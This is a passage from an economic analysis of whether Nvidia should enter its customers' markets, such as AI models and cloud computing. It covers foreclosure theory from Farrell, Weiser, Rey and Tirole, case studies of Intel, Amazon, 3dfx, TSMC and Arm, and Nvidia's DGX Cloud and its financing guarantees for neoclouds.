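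This is the logic behind Nvidia's free libraries, and it applies to free models too. But a CUDA library makes only Nvidia's chips more valuable, whereas a free model that also runs on Google's TPUs makes TPUs more valuable as well. Nvidia therefore has a stronger reason to pay for complements that need its hardware.

### The single-monopoly-profit argument

In the 1970s lawyers and economists of the Chicago School, including Robert Bork and Richard Posner, used similar reasoning to criticise antitrust law. Courts had worried that a monopolist would extend its power into neighbouring markets. The Chicago critics replied that a final product yields only one monopoly profit, and that the monopolist can already collect it through the price of the part it controls.

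Farrell and Weiser illustrate the argument with a video game console. Competing game developers give each console owner $100 of value beyond what the games cost. A monopoly in games would provide only $70. If the console maker took over the games market and earned $20 per user there, it would have to cut the console's price by $30 or sell fewer consoles. With the price cut, it would lose $10 per user overall. If it instead added its own games to the competition and raised the value to $105, it could charge $5 more for the console, so entry would be profitable even if its games only broke even.

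Farrell and Weiser call this internalising complementary efficiencies. The console maker earns less when the games market is badly organised and more when it is well organised, so it has a reason to enter only where entry adds value. On this argument, a company that only maximised its profit would follow something close to Huang's rule of doing "as much as needed, as little as possible". If so, Nvidia can follow the rule without unusual restraint, but it would also have good reason to drop it if one of the argument's conditions failed.

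Farrell and Weiser list eight exceptions, some of which matter only a little here. One is that a monopolist may enter in order to charge different customers different prices. Nvidia sells the same GPU to a drug company and to a chatbot start-up, and it could charge the drug company more if it also sold the drug-discovery software. Another is that managers may misjudge their own interests. In Farrell and Weiser's experience, businesspeople often find it counterintuitive to help outside firms compete with a division of their own company. That problem starts only after a supplier has entered, but it's a reason to doubt promises that an integrated supplier will treat everyone alike.

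Another exception, which Farrell and Weiser take from the economist Michael Whinston, fits Nvidia better. It arises when people can use the complement without the monopolist's product and large producers of the complement have an advantage. For example, a beach resort that drives out the local restaurants can profit from day visitors who never book a room. AI models meet both conditions, because they run on several companies' accelerators and most of the cost of developing one doesn't depend on how many people use it. A dominant Nvidia model could therefore earn money from TPU users, which Nvidia cannot do through the price of a GPU. Becoming dominant would be difficult, however, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are far ahead of Nvidia in selling models.

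### Protecting the chip business

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the supplier's monopoly in chips is secure. If it isn't, the supplier may accept a loss in a neighbouring market if doing so keeps a competitor out of its main market.

Carlton and Waldman (2002), in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, study how a monopolist can protect its monopoly by tying, which means selling one product only on condition that the buyer also takes another. They focus on industries with rapid technological change, where new competitors face entry costs and products become more valuable as more people use them. Suppose a rival can develop a better complement to the monopolist's chip now and a competing chip later. The complement costs 100 to develop and would bring in 60 now and another 60 later, including the profit on the new chip. The rival would go ahead,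 because 120 is more than 100. If the monopolist ties its own complement to its chip, the rival loses the first 60. The remaining 60 doesn't cover the cost of development, so the rival builds neither product. The monopolist keeps its monopoly, although it sells its customers a worse complement for a while.

According to Waldman, this in some sense formalises the US Justice Department's case against Microsoft over the Netscape browser. Netscape's browser complemented Windows, but developers could write programs that ran on the browser instead of on Windows. Microsoft feared that the operating system would then matter much less. In a later exchange with Tirole, Carlton and Waldman argued that tying can do this kind of harm in more circumstances than Tirole had allowed.

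For Nvidia, the nearest equivalent to the browser is software that makes the choice of chip unimportant, such as OpenAI's Triton. Nvidia has contributed to Triton and so far hasn't tried to exclude it. The model fits Nvidia's largest rivals poorly because it assumes a rival needs income from the complement to pay for its entry into chips. Google and Amazon already sell cloud services and design accelerators, and they can pay for both from their other businesses. The model fits a start-up with a new chip and little money much better. It also fits a small cloud company that wants to offer several makes of accelerator but depends on Nvidia for most of its supply.

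The fear of competition from customers can also be a reason not to enter their markets. Farrell and Weiser note that producers of complements are among the most likely entrants into a monopolist's market, because they know the field and gain from cheaper supplies. A cloud company that competes with Nvidia for cloud customers has one more reason to design its own chip.

### The commitment problem

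Selling to many customers has a drawback when the supplier negotiates with each privately. Rey and Tirole (2006), in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, illustrate this with a patent. The first company to take a licence will pay a lot if it expects few competitors. Once it has paid, the patent holder can make more money by selling further licences. Buyers expect this, so they offer less from the start.

A chip supplier can have the same problem. Suppose that the supplier in the worked example has two cloud customers and offers each of them 20 chips for a lump sum of 1,200. If both accept, they sell 40 units of computing at 60, each of them breaks even, and the supplier earns 1,600 after its costs. But once the first cloud company has signed, the supplier can do better by selling the second one 30 chips. The price of computing then falls to 50. The larger order brings in 1,500 and costs 600 to make,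 which leaves 900 for the supplier and the second company to share, compared with 800 from the smaller order. The first company now takes in only 1,000 for chips that cost it 1,200, so it won't sign if it expects this.

Hart and Tirole worked out the outcome of such bargaining, and Rey and Tirole extended the result to any number of customers. Each cloud company buys as many chips as it would at cost, and the supplier collects what the cloud companies earn. With two customers, the price of computing is 46.7 and the supplier earns 1,422. Adding customers makes the problem worse, whereas it would ease the problem if the supplier set a single public price.

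| Competing cloud companies | Supplier's profit with one public price per chip | Supplier's profit with private deals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 1,067 | 1,422 |
| 4 | 1,280 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 1,440 | 576 |
| Very many | 1,600 | Close to 0 |

A supplier that makes private deals can recover the full 1,600 by merging with one cloud company and cutting off the rest, because every chip it sold to an outsider would lower the price its own cloud could charge. Users would then pay 60. This answers the Chicago critics while keeping their premise that there is only one monopoly profit, because the supplier can't collect all of that profit without excluding someone.

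Rey and Tirole assume that a customer who gets an unexpected offer doesn't change its beliefs about its competitors' offers, and that customers order chips before they know what they can charge. They describe laboratory experiments that partly support the theory. Sales were often higher when the offers were secret, but the players' beliefs about each other's offers varied widely.

In the theory, the supplier can also solve its commitment problem without entering its customers' markets. It can build a reputation for restraint. It can also offer every customer the same terms, which is why Rey and Tirole think laws against discrimination can help a monopolist keep prices high. Huang's statement that Nvidia fills orders roughly in sequence and doesn't sell to the highest bidder is close to a promise of this kind. A visible limit on production also works. If the supplier in the example can make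 only 40 chips, it can't flood the market, and computing never costs less than 60. As long as TSMC's capacity limits Nvidia's output, the commitment problem gives Nvidia little reason to enter. That could change when supply catches up with demand.

Nvidia's customers also have alternatives, unlike those in the example. Rey and Tirole therefore add a second, less efficient supplier. Suppose that it can make an equivalent chip for 40, twice the main supplier's cost, and that there are two cloud companies. The main supplier then merges with one of them:

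| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computing | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| Chips that the outside cloud company buys | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| Profit of the outside cloud company | 278 | 178 |
| Combined profit of the supplier and its partner | 1,144 | 1,378 |

The main supplier still sells to the outside cloud company, because otherwise the second supplier would. But it now charges 40 for each chip, as much as the alternative would cost. The outsider buys half as many, and users pay more. The more expensive the alternative chip, the more the merger raises the price. This version is closer to Nvidia's position than the one with complete exclusion. It suggests that if Nvidia ever ran a large cloud, other clouds would probably still get GPUs, but on worse terms than Nvidia's own cloud.

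Rey and Tirole also explain why a supplier might leave its customers' markets. In 1995 AT&T decided to spin off its telephone equipment division, which became Lucent. The division's big customers included regional phone companies that were about to compete with AT&T. They had reason to fear that the division would favor AT&T, and they could have bought from other manufacturers. If enough customers would leave, a supplier earns more by separating the businesses than by using one to help the other. Nvidia faces a stronger version of this threat because several of its largest customers already have their own accelerators.

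### How entry weakens customers' innovation

A supplier can also harm its customers without wanting to exclude them. *Innovation, Rent Extraction, and Integration in Systems Markets* (Farrell and Katz, 2000) considers a product made of two parts that are useless separately. One company has a monopoly on one part, and several compete to make the other.

Suppose a system consists of a chip and a model. Users will pay 100 for a complete system, plus whatever the model's quality adds. The best independent model adds 30 and the next best adds 10, and neither costs anything to run. The lab with the best model can charge 20, because users would choose its rival if it charged more. The chip supplier sets its price last and charges the remaining 110. Now the supplier releases a free model that adds 25. The lab has to cut its price to 5, and the supplier raises the price of the chip to 125. Nobody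 uses the supplier's model, but releasing it moves 15 per system from the lab to the supplier.

Farrell and Katz call this an investment squeeze. The supplier gains nothing by driving the best lab out, because users would then take the supplier's own model and pay the same 125 for the chip. It doesn't gain from an even better leading model either, since the price of the chip depends on the second-best one. If a trailing lab improved its model so that it added 28 instead of 10, the best lab would have to cut its price to 2, and the supplier could charge 128. The supplier therefore has a reason to help the labs that are behind. But a lab that expects the squeeze will spend less on research. Farrell and Katz give an example with two labs, each of which can raise its chance of success by spending more. If success is worth 1,000 and a chance p of succeeding costs 1,000 × p², their formulas give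 these results:

| | Both labs independent | Supplier owns one lab |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, lab that the supplier buys | 33% | 50% |
| Chance of success, lab that stays independent | 33% | 25% |
| Profit of the independent lab | 111 | 63 |
| Combined profit of the supplier and the other lab | 222 | 250 |
| Total value after research costs | 333 | 313 |

Buying the lab is profitable for the supplier but reduces the total gain. The chance that at least one lab succeeds rises from 56 to 63 percent, but the supplier overspends on research because its research earns money even when the independent lab also succeeds and users gain nothing from a second success. The result is worse if the supplier can fix the price of its chip before the labs set their prices, because the supplier then takes nearly everything a successful lab would have earned, and no independent lab invests.

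These results depend on strong assumptions. Users in the basic model buy the same amount at any price up to a limit. If they buy more when prices fall, cheaper AI models are a real benefit that may outweigh the lost research. Farrell and Katz also find that the supplier's decision to enter is roughly efficient if independent labs can freely enter and leave the market. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, so their example with a fixed number of labs seems more realistic.

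Nvidia gives its Nemotron models away, which looks like the free model in the example. But a squeeze works only if the free model is good enough to limit what the best lab can charge, and Nvidia would get only part of the proceeds. Labs also run their models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's accelerators, so some of the gain from cheaper models would go to those companies. Nvidia also can't raise the price of a GPU it has already sold. The squeeze would be more serious for a company that builds software only for Nvidia's hardware if Nvidia released a free version of that software.

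### When withholding chips pays

The most direct form of foreclosure is to refuse to sell. Competition economists judge whether a supplier would gain from it with a calculation known as vertical arithmetic. Suppose that Nvidia ran a large cloud and withheld one chip from a competitor:

1. Nvidia loses mU, its margin on the chip.
2. The competitor has less computing to sell, and a share d of the lost business moves to Nvidia's cloud.
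3. On that business, Nvidia earns its cloud margin, mD, and also the margin on the chip that its own cloud uses.

Withholding the chip therefore pays if d × (mD + mU) is greater than mU.

Refusing to sell chips would be very expensive for Nvidia because its margin on them is so high. Suppose a chip sells for $28,000. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 percent, mU is $21,000. If Nvidia's cloud earns another $10,000 on each chip over its life, d has to exceed 21/31, or about 68 percent, for refusal to be profitable. The $10,000 is an assumption, but even if the cloud margin were as high as the chip margin, Nvidia would have to recapture half of the lost business. A new cloud would probably recapture far less. If tenants chose among the remaining clouds in proportion to their size, a cloud with 10 percent of that market would recapture 10 percent of the lost business.

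However, if the competitor's tenants move to a third cloud that also uses Nvidia's chips, Nvidia gets its chip margin back. If 30 percent of the tenants do so, d needs to exceed only about 47 percent. Withholding chips from a small neocloud would therefore cost Nvidia less than withholding them from Google, whose tenants could move to TPUs without leaving Google's cloud.

### When chips are scarce

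The calculation assumes that a withheld chip goes unsold. During a shortage, Nvidia can sell it to another customer or put it in its own cloud, and it earns the $21,000 either way. Withholding then costs nothing in lost chip sales, so the 68 percent threshold no longer applies, and moving a chip to its own cloud is profitable whenever mD is more than zero.

Hart and Tirole call this situation "scarce supplies". Suppose the supplier in the worked example can make only 20 chips. Users will pay 80 for each unit of computing, which is 60 more than a chip costs to make, so there is 1,200 to divide. Bargaining gives the supplier half and each of two cloud companies a quarter. If the supplier merges with one of them and sends it all the chips, the pair earns 1,200 instead of the 900 they would earn separately, and the other cloud company loses its 300. Users notice no difference at first, since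 they still get 20 units at 80 each. They lose only if the excluded company closes and other chip suppliers, having lost a customer, cut their capacity. In Hart and Tirole's model, the largest supplier has the most to gain from a merger.

Nvidia could get the same money without a cloud by charging more. With 20 chips to sell and many competing customers, it could charge 80 per chip and keep the whole 1,200, so it would gain nothing from entry. At a price of 60, it earns only 800, and the companies that get chips share the other 400. If Nvidia charges less than it could during a shortage, as Huang says it does, its customers keep money that Nvidia could collect by competing with them.

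Farrell and Weiser describe a similar exception, known as Baxter's Law after the official who led the US government's case against AT&T's telephone monopoly. When regulators hold down the price of a monopolist's main product, the monopolist has a reason to take its profit in a related, unregulated market. Nobody regulates GPU prices, but when Nvidia chooses to keep them low, it has the same incentive.

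How tempting it is for Nvidia to run its own cloud depends on why it holds its chip price down. Most likely, it wants customers to keep building data centres around its chips after the shortage ends. Using its own cloud to earn the money it gives up on price would put those later sales at risk. In the example with a cloud margin of $10,000, moving one chip from a customer to Nvidia's cloud would be a mistake if it led that customer to buy even half a chip less later, because half of $21,000 is $10,500. The cloud margin also has to cover land, power and buildings, which Nvidia's customers now pay for.

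## What happened when other suppliers entered their customers' markets

Running its own cloud service would pay off for Nvidia only if the companies it competed with kept buying its chips. Researchers have studied how customers react when a supplier competes with them at Intel, Amazon and the two big app stores. The chip companies 3dfx, TSMC and Arm are closer to Nvidia's business, but each is a single case with nothing to compare it against.

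### How Intel chose where to compete

In the 1990s Intel sold most of the processors in personal computers and left much of the rest of the machine to other companies. *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets* (Annabelle Gawer and Rebecca Henderson, 2007) examines Intel's choices, mainly through interviews with its managers. The managers believed that Intel lacked the skills to enter every complementary market, so it needed outside companies to keep investing. Those companies knew that Intel could squeeze their profits after they invested, as in Farrell and Katz's theory.

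Intel therefore limited where it competed. *Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) summarises Gawer and Henderson's finding that Intel entered the market for a complementary product only if that product contained a new interface to Intel's platform. An interface is a shared technical connection, like the slot that joins a graphics card to the rest of the computer. If motherboard makers were slow to adopt a new interface, Intel couldn't sell the processor that depended on it. Intel also entered some markets because it was dissatisfied with its partners' products and wanted to push them to improve.

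Intel's organisational structure supported its restraint. Managers called selling more processors "Job 1" and earning profits from complements "Job 2", and different groups did the two jobs. The Intel Architecture Lab, which worked on interfaces such as PCI and USB, had no profit target. Partners could trust its technical advice more easily because it had no competing product to sell.

The study covers only Intel and is based largely on what its own managers said, during years when the company was doing very well. The reassurance also had limits for Nvidia, which used to make chipsets for Intel's processors. Chipsets connect a processor to the other parts of a computer. In 2009 Intel went to court to argue that Nvidia's licence didn't cover Intel's newest processors, and Nvidia stopped developing chipsets for them. Two years later Intel agreed to pay Nvidia $1.5 billion in a settlement that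 also gave Intel access to Nvidia's patents.

Intel's rule would suit Nvidia quite well. NVLink and rack designs are interfaces, and Nvidia can't sell its next generation of GPUs unless someone builds systems that fit them. The rule would keep Nvidia out of cloud services, which aren't interfaces. But Nvidia has more to lose than Intel did from frightening its customers, because its largest customers can make their own processors and most of Intel's partners couldn't.

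### Amazon's choice of products

Amazon sells goods itself and lets other companies sell on its site. In June 2013 Zhu and Liu collected data on 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered. By April 2014 Amazon had started selling 4,852 of them, or 3 percent. At that pace, it would start selling about a sixth of such products within five years.

Amazon picked the successful ones. Zhu and Liu estimated how much each feature of a product changed the odds of entry, with the other features held constant:

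| Feature of the product | Change in the odds that Amazon enters |
|---|---|
| Price twice as high | +18% |
| Shipping cost twice as high | −7% |
| Sales rank twice as far from the top | −10% |
| Twice as many sellers | +22% |
| Average rating above 4, compared with no rating | +25% |
| One more answer a month from sellers to customers' questions | About −10% |

These effects are moderate. Doubling the number of sellers would raise a 3 percent chance of entry to about 3.6 percent. But Amazon preferred products that customers already liked, which suggests that it doesn't step in where sellers do a bad job.

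Zhu and Liu then matched each product that Amazon had entered with a similar one that it hadn't. Prices were about the same in both groups, but shipping cost buyers $1.84 less on average where Amazon had entered. The sales rank number was 57 percent lower, meaning the products sold better. Cheaper shipping probably accounts for some of the extra sales, and Amazon may also have displayed its own offers more prominently. Customers didn't rate the products any higher.

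By the second check, more than 40 percent of the outside sellers had dropped the product even where Amazon stayed out, and the share was 6 percentage points higher where Amazon had entered. Zhu and Liu also compared 954 affected sellers with 1,527 unaffected ones. The affected sellers cut the number of products they offered on Amazon by 24 percent relative to the others and became slightly less likely to use its warehouses and delivery service.

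That 24 percent could be a sign of discouragement, as Zhu and Liu believe, or part of it could be products lost directly to Amazon. They found an average of 1.59 lost products per affected seller, but sampled only one product in 200, so the true number was probably much higher. The affected sellers also tended to be larger, and larger sellers may have been cutting back for other reasons.

Zhu and Liu attribute the contrast with Intel to how much partners have to invest. A company that designs a component for Intel's processors spends a lot before it earns anything, and won't start if it expects Intel to take the market. An Amazon seller can list a product cheaply and make money for a few months even if Amazon later moves in. The last row of the table fits this explanation, because answering customers' questions is one of the few investments sellers make, and Amazon tended to avoid products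 that needed it. But Amazon may have just wanted to avoid the work, and the data can't separate the two motives.

By this measure Nvidia's customers resemble Intel's partners. A cloud company that builds a one-gigawatt data centre around Nvidia's systems commits more than $50 billion, and it will want to know what Nvidia plans to do. In another respect, the Amazon study offers the closest comparison to a cloud run by Nvidia, because Amazon sold the same goods as its sellers, just as Nvidia would rent out the same GPUs as CoreWeave.

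### Why the studies of apps disagree

App developers can make their products different from the platform owner's, and their reactions to its entry vary more. The two best-known studies of Google's Android reach nearly opposite results.

*Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) examines how Android developers responded when Google became more likely to enter their markets. Developers put less effort into improving the threatened apps, raised those apps' prices, and shifted their innovation to other apps. Wen and Zhu leave open whether this was good or bad overall. They note that the new areas may have been less lucrative for developers, but also that Android already had many redundant apps.

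*Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2016) examines how developers responded to Google Photos, an app for storing and editing pictures. Google released it without warning in May 2015, and it had 100 million monthly users within five months. The researchers took a random sample of apps and compared photography apps with apps in categories Google hadn't entered, for three months before and after the release. They used developers' update notes to identify major updates, meaning those that added features or content. The paper's final version covers 6,620 apps and estimates that Google's entry made major updates to photography apps 9.6 percent more likely.

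Foerderer and colleagues found more support for the idea that Photos drew attention to the whole category, which brought the other apps more users and feedback, than for the idea that developers were racing to keep up with Google.

Timing explains some of the conflict. The developers Wen and Zhu studied saw the threat coming and could spend their money elsewhere. The makers of photography apps had already built their products when Google surprised them, so updating them was an inexpensive response. Three months is also too short to show whether they were still investing a year later. Nor do updates necessarily mean that a developer is succeeding. *App Store Marketplace Competition* (2023) found that new Google apps reduced the number of people using other developers' apps, while Apple's new apps had positive effects on developers. A developer losing users to Google might well release more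 updates.

The effect of a supplier's entry also depends on the market. In *Sherlocking*, Leyden (2026) examined 22 cases between 2016 and 2021 in which Apple entered a market in its own App Store, comparing apps in those markets with similar apps in Google's store. The title is developers' slang for this kind of entry, after an Apple search tool called Sherlock. Leyden's earlier draft, which counted 23 cases, found no meaningful response in many markets, and the apps most similar to Apple's often fared very differently from the rest. The result of a study of one entry, such as Google Photos, could therefore depend heavily on which entry was chosen.

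The effect on outside sellers also varies between online shops. On JD.com, a Chinese site that works much like Amazon, outside sellers charged 1.2 percent more and sold 4.8 percent more after JD.com introduced competing products, according to UCLA Anderson Review. That amounts to about 6 percent more revenue. JD.com chose cheap, popular items, whereas Amazon tended to choose more expensive ones, so sellers on JD.com may have had more room to switch to higher-priced products.

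Few of the positive findings in these studies apply to GPUs. Companies that rent accelerators already know about neoclouds, so an Nvidia cloud wouldn't bring them much more attention. During a shortage, each GPU that Nvidia keeps is one that a customer doesn't get, whereas an app store can list another app at almost no cost. Nvidia also can't ignore a hyperscaler the way Amazon, which had more than two million outside sellers in 2013, could ignore almost any one of them.

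One finding about apps probably applies to chips too. *Competing with the platform* (2024) studied Apple's release of its Files app. Developers who also sold on another platform repositioned their products, while those who depended on Apple alone committed more deeply to their existing market. Developers did not respond this way when Microsoft and SanDisk, also large companies, entered. If Nvidia opened a cloud, Google and Amazon could likewise shift towards their own accelerators, while a neocloud with only Nvidia's GPUs would have to stay in the market and compete. A calm reaction from neoclouds would therefore be weak evidence that they were unharmed.

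### 3dfx and the board makers

3dfx competed with Nvidia in the 1990s and was for a while the most successful maker of graphics chips for PC games. It sold its Voodoo chips to companies such as Diamond Multimedia and Creative, which built them into graphics boards sold under their own brands. In December 1998, 3dfx agreed to buy a board maker, STB Systems, for about $141 million in shares. It then kept its next chip, the Voodoo3, mostly for its own boards.

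After 3dfx bought STB, Diamond and Creative needed another chip supplier, and Nvidia had a good chip. Nvidia also lost business, because STB had been one of its largest customers, but it gained far more than it lost. Its revenue rose from $158 million in the year ending January 1999 to $735 million two years later. In November 2000, 3dfx announced that it would stop making boards and return to selling chips to other companies, but it was too late. In December it agreed to sell its main assets to Nvidia for $70 million in cash and a million Nvidia shares.

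3dfx had problems besides competing with its customers, although people often tell its story as one of a supplier betraying them. The Voodoo3 displayed games in fewer colours than Nvidia's competing chip. Nvidia released its GeForce 256 in the autumn of 1999, and 3dfx's answer, the Voodoo5, didn't reach shops until the middle of 2000. Board makers would have bought fewer 3dfx chips in those months even if 3dfx hadn't owned STB.

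Other graphics companies offer a rough comparison. S3 bought Diamond in 1999 and left the graphics-chip business within about two years, but its chips were also weak. ATI had long made its own boards and did well, and it later began supplying other board makers, so making both chips and boards did not necessarily ruin a company. But ATI had few board-making customers to lose, whereas 3dfx gave up its main sales channel just before it needed help selling a late product. The purchase also left 3dfx with a factory and unsold boards to pay for. It probably turned a bad product delay into the company's failure, but it's hard to believe it would have ruined a company with the best chip.

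Like Nvidia with CUDA, 3dfx had a programming interface, Glide, that worked only with its own chips, and many early 3D games used it. Glide didn't keep board makers from leaving, because most new games also ran through Microsoft's Direct3D, which any chip could support. Nvidia's customers can't leave as fast as Diamond did. Nvidia's software covers far more uses than Glide did and has had 20 years to spread. Cloud companies also have to plan power, cooling and networking years ahead, whereas a board maker could switch chips in its next product.

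Nvidia has since entered its own customers' market too, though in a milder way. In 2016 it began selling graphics cards called Founders Editions alongside those of its board partners. EVGA, a large American partner, stopped making graphics cards in 2022 and complained, among other things, that Nvidia's own cards undercut it. EVGA didn't move to AMD, and gamers bought Nvidia cards from other companies instead. A small neocloud's tenants could similarly move to another cloud with Nvidia's GPUs.

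### TSMC's promise

Morris Chang founded TSMC in Taiwan in 1987 to make chips that other companies had designed. At the time, a designer without a factory usually had to rent spare capacity from a company that sold its own chips. That company could push the order aside when its own products were selling well, and it saw the designs of a possible competitor. TSMC promised never to sell chips under its own brand, which made it safe for designers to do without factories. Nvidia was one of the companies that did.

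TSMC has profited from not competing with its customers, and its gross margin was about 60 percent in 2025. A chip factory is so expensive that it has to run nearly full, and TSMC can fill its factories with orders from companies that compete with each other, such as Nvidia and AMD. If it sold its own accelerator, it would gain one product but put those orders at risk.

Samsung made the main processors for Apple's early iPhones while selling competing phones of its own. Apple sued Samsung over the design of those phones in 2011, started moving processor production to TSMC in 2014, and has used only TSMC for new processors since 2016. Apple also had technical reasons for the move, so the rivalry explains only part of it.

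TSMC's promise not to compete with its customers covers only the finished products they sell. TSMC has expanded into advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and it competes with specialist packaging companies there. This is work next to its own, much as networking and racks are for Nvidia.

Nvidia could make a promise that outsiders can check, such as never renting out computing to the public. Anyone can check whether TSMC sells a branded chip, but nobody outside Nvidia can check whether it has done only "as much as needed". Nvidia's customers, like TSMC's, also need to trust their supplier with confidential information. TSMC receives its customers' designs, and the Nvidia engineers who speed up a lab's software presumably learn something about models the lab hasn't released.

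But Nvidia couldn't copy TSMC completely. TSMC makes what customers have already designed, whereas Nvidia often has to write libraries or models before anyone knows that a use for its chips exists. Nvidia also sells to companies at every layer of the stack, so a ban on competing with any customer would rule out most of its software. And a promise not to compete doesn't settle who gets chips first in a shortage, since TSMC's customers still compete with each other for its capacity.

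### Arm starts selling chips

The British company Arm is now trying the opposite course. For more than 30 years it designed processors and licensed the designs to other companies for a fee plus a royalty on each chip. On 24 March 2026 it announced its first production chip, a general-purpose processor for AI data centres called the AGI CPU (Arm, 2026). Meta helped to develop the chip and is its lead customer. Arm planned to ship it by the end of 2026 and to report chip sales separately starting in fiscal 2028, according to *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028* (Wang, 2026).

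In Arm's case, Nvidia is a customer. It tried to buy Arm in 2020 and gave up two years later, and it still builds its Grace and Vera processors on Arm's technology. eWeek's *‘A Defining Moment’* names Nvidia, Google and Amazon among the licensees that Arm now competes with.

Under Huang's test, the case that Arm needed to enter is mixed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already had Arm-based server processors but kept them for their own clouds. A company such as Meta that wanted to buy one had few choices, mainly Nvidia and Ampere, a specialist that Arm's majority owner, SoftBank, bought in 2025. Arm says partners asked it for more ways to use its technology. Buyers did lack options, although another licensee might have provided them.

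Arm's incentives will change if the plan works, but it would still have a strong reason to look after its licensees. eWeek reports that Arm expects $15 billion a year from the chip within five years and $25 billion in total revenue by 2031. Chips would then account for most of its sales, but not necessarily most of its profit, because Arm keeps nearly all of its licensing revenue as gross margin. If it kept half of its chip revenue as gross margin, which is only an assumption, chips would contribute $7.5 billion in gross profit and the other $10 billion of revenue would contribute nearly $10 billion.

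The licensees have so far reacted in different ways. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia all sent congratulations for the announcement, according to techyes (2026), but this is weak evidence of approval because they will need Arm's designs for years. Qualcomm, which makes smartphone chips, has fought Arm in court in a dispute that began well before the new chip. It accused Arm of withholding software patches and the tools Qualcomm needed to verify its processors. In October 2026 a Delaware jury found that Arm had broken its licence agreement with Qualcomm and intentionally interfered with Qualcomm's business relationship with Meta. The jury awarded only $2 and rejected several other claims, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2*. The judge could still suspend Qualcomm's royalty payments for five years.

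Competition authorities worry about the same kind of conduct. Bloomberg's *Arm Is Said to Face US Antitrust Probe Over Chip Technology* (2026), citing anonymous sources, reported in May that the US Federal Trade Commission was examining whether Arm would refuse licences or lower their quality. An inquiry doesn't establish that Arm did anything wrong.

Arm's business hasn't suffered yet. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties* that revenue for the quarter to September 2026 rose 27 percent to a record $1.44 billion, mostly because of licensing deals. But some of Arm's licensing income comes from SoftBank, and its royalties come from designs that customers chose years ago. Licensees that want to leave can use RISC-V, a set of processor instructions that anyone may use without paying Arm. Qualcomm bought Ventana, a designer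 of RISC-V processors, in December 2025. Moving to RISC-V requires adapting software as well as designing new chips, so even a licensee that decided to leave in March 2026 would still be paying Arm today.

Arm's good quarter shouldn't reassure Nvidia much for that reason, and also because their products differ. Arm can license a design to one more company without taking it away from another, while each GPU goes to a single buyer. Qualcomm could sue because its long-term licence gave it enforceable rights. A cloud company that has bought this year's GPUs doesn't automatically have a right to next year's, so it might have no contract to enforce if Nvidia started to favour its own cloud.

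## Cloud computing: DGX Cloud and the financing of smaller clouds

Nvidia has no large public cloud of its own to favour. It once sold cloud computing under its own name, using machines in other companies' data centres, but it now uses most of that capacity itself. It has far more money at stake in helping smaller clouds borrow, and in return it takes a share of what some of them earn.

### DGX Cloud and Lepton

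Nvidia launched DGX Cloud in March 2023. Customers rented sets of eight data-centre GPUs starting at $36,999 a month, or about $6.30 per GPU per hour. The price included software for managing training jobs and help from Nvidia's engineers. Oracle hosted the service first, and Microsoft and Google followed. Each host bought the hardware from Nvidia and installed it in its own data centre. Nvidia then rented the machines back and resold access to them.

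Hosting DGX Cloud gave a cloud provider a reliable tenant, but Nvidia dealt with the users and learned what they needed. Amazon did not agree to host the service until November 2023.

Nvidia could defend DGX Cloud under Huang's rule in its first year or so, when few companies could rent a large cluster of GPUs with the fast networking that training requires. That defence weakened as the hosts began to offer such clusters themselves. DGX Cloud also had a pricing problem, because the host wanted a margin on the rent and Nvidia wanted another on top (double marginalisation). By 2025 many smaller clouds were charging $2 to $3 an hour for an H100.

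Nvidia tried a different role that year when it bought the start-up Lepton AI and, in May, announced DGX Cloud Lepton, a marketplace where developers could find GPUs at CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale and other clouds. The clouds owned the machines, and Nvidia supplied the marketplace and the tools. A marketplace helps small clouds without a sales force. It also makes clouds easier to compare and replace, which lowers rental prices and helps Nvidia sell more chips.

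By September 2025 journalists were reporting that Nvidia had given up most of its effort to win outside customers for DGX Cloud. But it didn't cut back on renting capacity from cloud providers. Its multi-year cloud agreements had grown from $12.6 billion to $26.0 billion by October 2025, according to the accounts on Boardroom Alpha's site. In its filing for the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) put them at $29 billion and said that the capacity supported research on its own open models and self-driving software. Nvidia has therefore become a large customer of the cloud providers, which means it can put pressure on them but doesn't compete with them for customers when it rents capacity for its own research.

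### How Nvidia helps neoclouds to borrow

A neocloud has to pay for GPUs and buildings before it collects any rent. Lenders will cover most of the cost if a company with a strong credit rating has signed a long contract for the capacity. CoreWeave borrowed billions of dollars in 2023 and 2024 against contracts with customers such as Microsoft. A cloud that wants to rent to many start-ups finds it harder to borrow, because start-ups can't give lenders the same security.

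The simplest way Nvidia helps smaller clouds is by buying their shares. The news site The Information estimates that Nvidia's stakes in these companies, including investments it has promised but not yet made, total more than $7 billion (cited in Parekh 2026, *AI*). This money helps cover the part of a project that lenders won't finance. If a cloud company fails, Nvidia loses its stake but owes nothing more.

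Nvidia can also promise to buy capacity that a cloud company can't sell. In his interview with Huang, Patel mentioned Nvidia's $2 billion investment in CoreWeave and its backstop of up to $6.3 billion, which CoreWeave had disclosed in September 2025. Until April 2032, Nvidia has to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to anyone else, up to that limit. It pays nothing under the backstop if CoreWeave's data centres are full.

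A third method is to guarantee a cloud's rent on its land, power and building. Nvidia could owe at most $3.5 billion under these guarantees, according to its filing. The amount falls as the clouds pay their landlords over five to seven years, and the clouds have set aside $712 million to cover part of the risk.

The filing gives these sums for Nvidia's support to customers, including a much larger guarantee that it signed in August 2026:

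| Form of support | Maximum ($bn) | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to rent capacity from AI clouds | 36.0 | When the clouds don't rent it to others |
| Guarantees of AI clouds' leases | 3.5 | When a cloud defaults |
| Data-centre leases that Nvidia expects to pass on | 20.0 | From fiscal 2028 or 2029, until someone takes over the lease |
| Guarantees for a site in Ohio that OpenAI will use | 105.0 | When OpenAI's affiliate defaults |
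| Total | 164.5 | |

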